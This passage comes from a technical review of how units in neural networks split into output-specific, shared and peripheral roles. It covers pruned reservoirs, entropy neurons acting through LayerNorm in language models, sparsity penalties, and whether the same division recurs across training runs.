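Only Mackey-Glass shows a clear advantage. It is also the only series the reservoirs predicted well, so the other four are poor tests of which units matter. On those four, even removing 200 random units reduced the error. Removing a unit without harm therefore does not prove that it was peripheral, because the whole reservoir may have been too large or too strongly connected.

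In a second comparison, Laudari and Adhikari rescaled each pruned reservoir to a set spectral radius and tried other ways of choosing units. None of the methods used readout weights, and none was best on every dataset. Choosing by the variance of activity gave the lowest error on Mackey-Glass and the highest on the other four. Choosing by the size of the recurrent weights beat the other pruning methods on electricity and wind, while random removal did best on solar radiation.

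Rescaling often mattered more than the choice of units. On the electricity data, rescaling raised the error of dynamical mode pruning by 0.204 on average, whereas choosing units by that method instead of at random lowered the error by only 0.003. Rescaling also makes the deletions in the evolved reservoirs harder to interpret. Yadav scales the recurrent weights to a fixed spectral radius, so if the algorithm repeats this after deleting a unit on a loop, every remaining connection changes. The error might then rise even if the unit itself contributed little.

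### When most of the network is unread

In *Sparse RNNs can support high-capacity classification*, Turcu and Abbott (2022) trained the recurrent connections of networks to sort random patterns into two categories. Each unit received one number from each pattern, and the output was the average activity of a small random group of units. They found that the activity of units without a connection to the output could not be used to classify the patterns at any time.

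A network can still need units that its output reads only weakly. In one set of experiments, networks of 100 units learned 1,000 patterns almost perfectly, although the output read only about ten units. On their own, those ten would receive a tenth of each pattern and have about ten connections among themselves. Turcu and Abbott report a limit of roughly two patterns per trained connection, so the ten units alone could learn only about 20 patterns. The other 90 must therefore help, even though their activity does not contain the answer in a usable form.

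Accuracy dropped when the networks had so few connections that some units were cut off, but it stayed high in equally sparse networks where at least 95% of the units could all reach one another.

A similar separation can occur between directions of activity. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, write the output at any moment as

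z = ρ ‖w_out‖ ‖x‖

where x is the hidden activity and ρ measures how well it lines up with the readout direction. For a given output and level of activity, larger readout weights require a smaller ρ. Schuessler and colleagues trained networks with small or large initial readout weights and found two regimes. In aligned networks, the strongest patterns of activity lie along the readout directions. In oblique networks, they lie mostly outside them.

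One task was to produce a rotating signal. In an aligned network, the two largest principal components of the activity were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). In an oblique network, the top two explained almost none of the output (R² = 0.005), and a good reconstruction required eight components.

Activity that the output barely reads still had lasting effects on the network. When Schuessler and colleagues briefly pushed the oblique network's activity along a readout direction, the output jumped sharply, but the network soon returned to its normal rhythm. An equally large push along the strongest component caused a smaller immediate jump but permanently shifted the timing of the rhythm. Across five tasks, oblique networks were much more sensitive in the long term to pushes along their strongest components than along the readout directions, while aligned networks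 were about equally sensitive to both.

These results concern directions, so they don't show whether any particular unit is peripheral or important. They also depend on recurrent connections that can sustain activity. The linear approximation used earlier implies that even the slowest-decaying component of activity in Yadav's reservoirs shrinks to about 3% of its size in 20 steps. Unread activity in these reservoirs can carry a trace of a recent pulse, but it probably cannot maintain a rhythm.

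### Neurons that act through normalisation

A weakly read unit can affect the outputs without driving any other unit if the network rescales the units' activities before the readout. Many language models do this with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a list of activities from each one and divides by their standard deviation. A final matrix then turns the result into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

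In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied units in the last hidden layer called entropy neurons. These have unusually large outgoing weights, but their output lies in directions that the final matrix shrinks almost to zero. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 available directions are shrunk this much. Entropy neurons would count as peripheral if they were classified by their direct effects on the token scores.

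Their activity still increases the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides, which shrinks all the scores and makes the model less confident. Suppose two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor, the scores become 1.5 and 0.5. The first token is still more likely, but its probability falls to 73%.

To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a unit's activity at its average and recorded the change in the model's loss. They let the divisor change when measuring the total effect and held it constant when measuring the direct effect. The two effects hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen units, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and for some of these the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA2 7B.

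Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues later removed the indirect route in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) by replacing LayerNorm's changing divisor with a constant and fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work with the constant. Fixing any one of three entropy neurons at its average value made predictions worse in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning may explain part of this change, because the effect also weakened in a fine-tuned control model that kept LayerNorm, but it disappeared completely only when the divisor was constant.

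Other ablations affected models' answers as well as their confidence. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that fixing 30 entropy neurons at their average values consistently made a model more confident on a question-answering dataset, while doing the same to 50 random units in the same layer had almost no effect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined cases where a prompt contradicted what a model had learned in training. Removing the entropy neurons from the model Phi-1.5 changed the source of its answers more than removing almost any of 100 random groups of the same size, and shifted many answers towards the information in the prompt.

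## Does training produce the same division each time?

Yadav's ten evolved reservoirs differed in size, but the share of units in each group changed little. Yadav takes this as a sign that the task determines the division, but the training method could also be responsible, since it was the same in all ten runs. Stable shares also don't mean that corresponding units took the same roles. In Shultz and Elman's networks, the same distinctions recurred across runs, although different units carried them.

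### One function, many divisions

In a linear network, the task alone cannot determine the division. Take a two-layer network with hidden activity h = W₁x and output y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q,

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

A second network, with input weights QW₁ and readout weights W₂Q⁻¹, therefore gives the same output for every input. This second network has different units, and training could have produced it instead, so the change is more than a new description of one network's activity along different axes.

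The table shows three networks that copy input x₁ to output A and input x₂ to output B. The last column gives the sum of the squares of all the weights in both layers.

| Activity of units 1 and 2 | Weights to A | Weights to B | Labels | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | A-specific, B-specific | 4 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 | Shared, shared | 4 |
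| x₁, x₁ + x₂ | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | Shared, B-specific | 6 |

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out which constraints reduce this freedom. They compared four sets of solutions, all with the lowest possible training error:

- all such solutions, with no further constraint
- those with the smallest overall function, ‖W₂W₁‖²
- those with the smallest hidden activity and readout weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains the training inputs
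- those with the smallest weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²

The first two sets allow almost any hidden activity. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a solution whose hidden activity forms an elephant when plotted. In the other two sets, the training data determine how similar the hidden activity is for any two inputs, but the activity can be rotated or reflected, which changes the readout weights. In the table, the constraint on weight size rules out the third network but allows the first two. Even the strictest constraint therefore does not determine whether the units are specific or shared.

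Random noise in the weights favours solutions with small hidden activity and small readout weights, but noise in the inputs and the need to perform well on new data do not. Ridge regression penalises only the readout weights, which a network can shrink by making its hidden units more active. Yadav's penalty was also very small.

Arbitrary rotations can change a ReLU network's function, but Braun and colleagues list other changes that don't. One is to add units with zero outgoing weights and any input weights, which can make the peripheral group arbitrarily large. Another is to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, which can turn one output-specific unit into two peripheral ones. A network's function therefore doesn't determine how large each group is or which units belong to it.

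These constructed examples show what is possible, not what training usually produces. When Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights, networks with extra or duplicated units got worse faster than the trained networks they came from. Training that rewards robustness to such noise might therefore avoid some of these solutions.

### What a typical solution looks like

van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, studied very wide feedforward networks. They sampled at random from the networks that fit the training data, with a preference for small weights, and found that the division of labour depended on the activation function.

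In linear networks, every unit responded to every class to some degree, and the readout weights followed a Gaussian distribution. In the simplest task, with unrelated inputs and targets of 0 or 1, the formula for the weights makes those to different classes independent. If the outputs were put on a common scale and the units sorted with a cut-off, the proportions of output-specific, shared and peripheral units would be those expected by chance from Gaussian weights. They would depend only on the cut-off and be nearly the same in every large network.

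With a sigmoid activation function, large groups of units had the same readout weights. Which groups appeared depended on how the researchers coded the training targets, even though the classification problem stayed the same. In a task with three classes, the target was 1 for the correct class and a lower number for the other two. When the lower number was 0.1, some units responded to a single class and others to a pair. By 0.4, the single-class units had disappeared, and at 0.5 a few units responded to all three classes.

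The division was different again in ReLU networks. In a network of 500 units, three had very large readout weights and each responded to one class, while the rest had much smaller weights and carried little information about the classes. Sorting by readout weight would easily pick out these three units, but a rule that ignores sign could label them all as shared, because each had a positive weight to its own class and negative weights to the others.

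The theory assumes very large networks and an unusual form of regularisation, whose strength depends on the amount of training data. It does not cover reservoirs. Still, it predicts that the activation function strongly affects whether units specialise, which is consistent with the difference Saha and colleagues found between softplus and tanh networks.

Training may put different units in each group every time, even when the groups themselves are predictable. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's theory, exchanging the roles of any two units in a layer gives an equally typical solution. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks in which each unit comes to specialise in one cluster of inputs. It finds that if training starts from small random hidden weights, each unit is equally likely to specialise in any cluster, regardless of which clusters the other units specialise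 in.

If each of 1,000 units were assigned at random to one of four clusters, the cluster sizes would be stable across runs, at about 250 units each, give or take 14. But a given unit would specialise in the same cluster in two runs only a quarter of the time.

### Specialisation from a sparsity penalty

If the division depends on training, changing the training but not the task should change the division. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested this by varying a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Their networks had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units and received two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b. They had seven outputs for each of the five rules they learned at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Shi and colleagues trained 30 networks at each penalty strength.

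They scored individual weights, not units. To measure a weight's importance to a rule, they set the weight to zero and recorded the average squared change in that rule's outputs. To follow specialisation during training, they used a cheaper estimate based on gradients. For each rule, they kept only the top quarter of the scores in each weight matrix, and calculated how far each weight's importance was concentrated on one rule:

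z = (Σ_r p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

Here p_r is the share of the weight's importance that belongs to rule r, after adjusting for the size of each rule's outputs. A weight that matters for only one rule has z = 1, one that matters equally for two rules has z = 0.375, and one that matters equally for all five has z = 0. A layer's specialisation score is the average of z, with more important weights counting for more.

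In the deepest of the three blocks of hidden weights, the median score at the end of training was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with a weak one and 0.883 with a strong one. Doubling the strong penalty did not raise the score further. The first block remained much less specialised. A penalty on squared weights, the kind used in ridge regression, produced less specialisation in the deeper layers than the penalty on absolute weights did.

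The score can be high by chance. If the top quarter of the weights for each rule were chosen independently at random and were equally important, the score would be about 0.51. The result without a penalty is well below this, so the same weights tended to matter to several rules. But weights whose individual scores fall below a fixed minimum do not count, and a sparsity penalty pushes many weights below it. If only 5% of the weights counted for each rule, random selections would score about 0.88. Some of the rise to 0.883 may therefore come from having fewer important weights. Shuffling each rule's individual scores among the weights would show how much.

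Shi and colleagues also tested specialisation more directly by keeping the weights selected for one rule and silencing the rest. With the strong penalty, the remaining network was nearly as accurate on that rule as the full network, and less accurate on the others. Without a penalty, it needed many more weights and lost more accuracy on that rule. This is better evidence that the penalty created specialisation.

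Making one rule count five times as much during training also changed the sets of weights selected, both for that rule and for the others. When the emphasised rule was ab or a(a + b), the selected weights gave an accuracy, relative to the full network, that was 16 to 19 percentage points higher on their own rule than on the others. The gap was much smaller when the emphasised rule was a² or b².

The 30 runs are good evidence that the general pattern repeats, with the strongest specialisation in the deepest layer, but they do not show that corresponding weights serve the same rules in different runs.

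### Specialisation as part of the objective

Researchers can also train for separation directly. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, divided the 40 tanh units of a recurrent network into two equal groups before training. The network had to remember two independent bits and report each through its own output. Training minimised

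L = L_task + λ_reg L_reg + λ_I Î

where L_task is the error on the task and L_reg penalises squared weights. Î is an estimate of the mutual information between the groups, which measures how much the activity of one group reveals about the other.

Tomoda and colleagues scored output separation, or how differently the two groups connected to the outputs, from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.526 ± 0.261 over 20 runs. If both groups have the same total readout weight and mirror each other, a score of 0.526 means that about 76% of each group's weight goes to its preferred output and 24% to the other.

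The objective rewarded independence between the groups, so this separation did not arise spontaneously from learning to remember two bits. All 20 networks trained without the mutual information term also learned the task, but most of their units responded to both bits. The objective did not specify which group should serve which output, but when the two bits are independent, assigning one to each group is an obvious way to reduce the information the groups share.

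Training can also silence one of the groups. In 10 of the 20 runs, the recurrent weights did not form clear modules. Tomoda and colleagues show one such network, in which one group handled both bits and training had largely eliminated the other group's connections. A readout classification would probably label the active group as shared and the other as peripheral, even though the task and objective were the same as in the runs with two specialised groups. The average separation describes neither outcome well.

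A second task, in which a different type of recurrent network separated two mixed chaotic signals, gives reason for caution about readout weights in particular. The table compares how clearly the units divide by readout weight with how clearly they divide by the correlation between their activity and the outputs.

| Training | Readout weights | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information and squared-weight penalties | 0.173 ± 0.151 | 0.494 ± 0.285 |
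| Mutual information penalty only | 0.041 ± 0.032 | 0.460 ± 0.285 |

Removing the squared-weight penalty almost eliminated the division in the readout weights but hardly changed the division in activity. Labels based on readout weights could therefore appear or disappear with the penalty, even when the units' activity stays about as specialised.

### When separate modules specialise

Building separate modules into a network is not always enough to make them specialise. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) connected two recurrent modules and gave each an image of a handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether the two had the same parity (both odd or both even). The task suited a division of labour because each module could recognise its own digit and send only that digit's parity to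 the other.

They varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the modules are disconnected. With 25 units in each module, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, which corresponds to fewer than about 11% of the possible connections. It rose sharply only when Q was close to the maximum. Three measures agreed on this: how well a new classifier could identify each digit from a module's activity, how much performance fell without the module, and how similar the module's activity was for images of the same digit.

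The modules specialised more when they had few units or few connections between them, and when each received its own digit. If both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both. A strong statistical relationship between the two digits prevented specialisation, because one digit already revealed a lot about the other.

Yadav's reservoirs have no predefined modules, so the comparison is loose. Their small size should encourage specialisation, but their excitatory and inhibitory populations are closely coupled and all the units depend on one stimulus, which should discourage it.

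Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation changed over time. When the modules had many connections, specialisation fell as soon as they began to communicate. Readout weights are fixed, so they cannot capture this change.

### What has to repeat

Recurrent networks do not always find the same solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) presents several tasks on which networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes the opposite problem: a preference for simple solutions leads separately trained networks to effectively the same one. Networks with different architectures can share the same arrangement of fixed points even when their activity looks different.

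Training can also reproduce a division only in part. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that the units producing the theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others across most training runs, while the relations among the units producing the alpha, beta and gamma rhythms varied. Reporting only that every network could produce all four rhythms would miss this difference.

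To test whether roles repeat across networks, researchers have to decide which units correspond. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) notes that early attempts to match individual units had limited success, but that Gurnee and colleagues later found some matching neurons in separately trained GPT-2 models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains how they scored each neuron. They took its highest correlation with any neuron in another network, subtracted its highest correlation with randomly rotated neurons from that network, and averaged the difference over four other networks. If the rotated neurons match just as well, the networks may share directions of activity, but there is no evidence that they share individual units.

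The evolved reservoirs could be compared in a similar way by running them all on the same pulses and correlating their units' activity, ignoring sign because the sign of a tanh unit is arbitrary. Many units probably have similar activity, so a unit in one reservoir could match several in another. It would then be better to match groups of similar units and compare how each group's readout weight is divided between E and I.

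Yadav writes that all ten runs began from the same seed network. If this means the same 25 units with the same connections, the surviving seed units can be matched directly across runs. The comparison should include only seed units that both outputs could read, because the others would partly agree for reasons unrelated to training.

Some labels will agree by chance. With Yadav's group shares, two networks with randomly assigned labels would agree on about 27% of their matched units:

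0.19² + 0.23² + 0.20² + 0.38² ≈ 0.27

Agreement would have to be clearly higher than this for the labels to count as repeatable. It should also be reported for each group, because a high overall figure that came mostly from peripheral units would not be evidence that E-specific and I-specific roles repeat.

Ten runs are enough to reveal common outcomes but not rare ones. If one run in ten ends in a different kind of division, the chance of missing it is 35% with ten runs and 4% with 30. Researchers should also report the individual runs, since an average can hide two distinct outcomes, as it did in Tomoda and colleagues' networks.

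Training with more random seeds can show that a division is not an accident of one run, but it can't separate the effect of the task from that of the training method. To do that, researchers would have to change the method and keep the task the same. In the evolved reservoirs, they could easily vary the probability, currently one-half, that each output is allowed to read a new unit. If the share of I-specific units rises or falls with that probability while the predictions stay equally accurate, the share depends at least partly on the growth rule.
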